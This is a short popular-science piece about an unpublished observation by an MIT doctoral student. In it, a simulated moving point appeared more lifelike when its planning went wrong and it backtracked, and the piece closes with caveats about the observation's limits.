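An unpublished observation suggests that mistakes may make moving shapes look alive. People have long known that simple moving shapes can look alive. A short film from 1944 showed only some triangles and a circle moving around, but viewers described a fight, a rescue or a love story.

A doctoral student working with a cognitive science group at MIT suspected that whether a moving shape looks alive depends on how far ahead it seems to plan. To test this, the student simulated a point that moves through a landscape with two good resting places, one better than the other. When the point planned only a moment ahead, it looked like a ball rolling downhill. When it planned far enough ahead to cross a barrier and reach the better place, it moved smoothly and, to the student's surprise, still looked mechanical. But sometimes the program settled on a poor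 plan, and the point looked much more like a living thing after it took a few steps in the wrong direction and turned back.

This is one person's impression of a few animations, not an experiment with viewers. It also concerns what looks like an agent rather than what is one, since the same kind of program produced the smooth path and the clumsy one. Viewers can also interpret the clumsy path as something other than a mistake. One reader thought the point seemed to change its mind, as it might after receiving new information that the viewer couldn't see.
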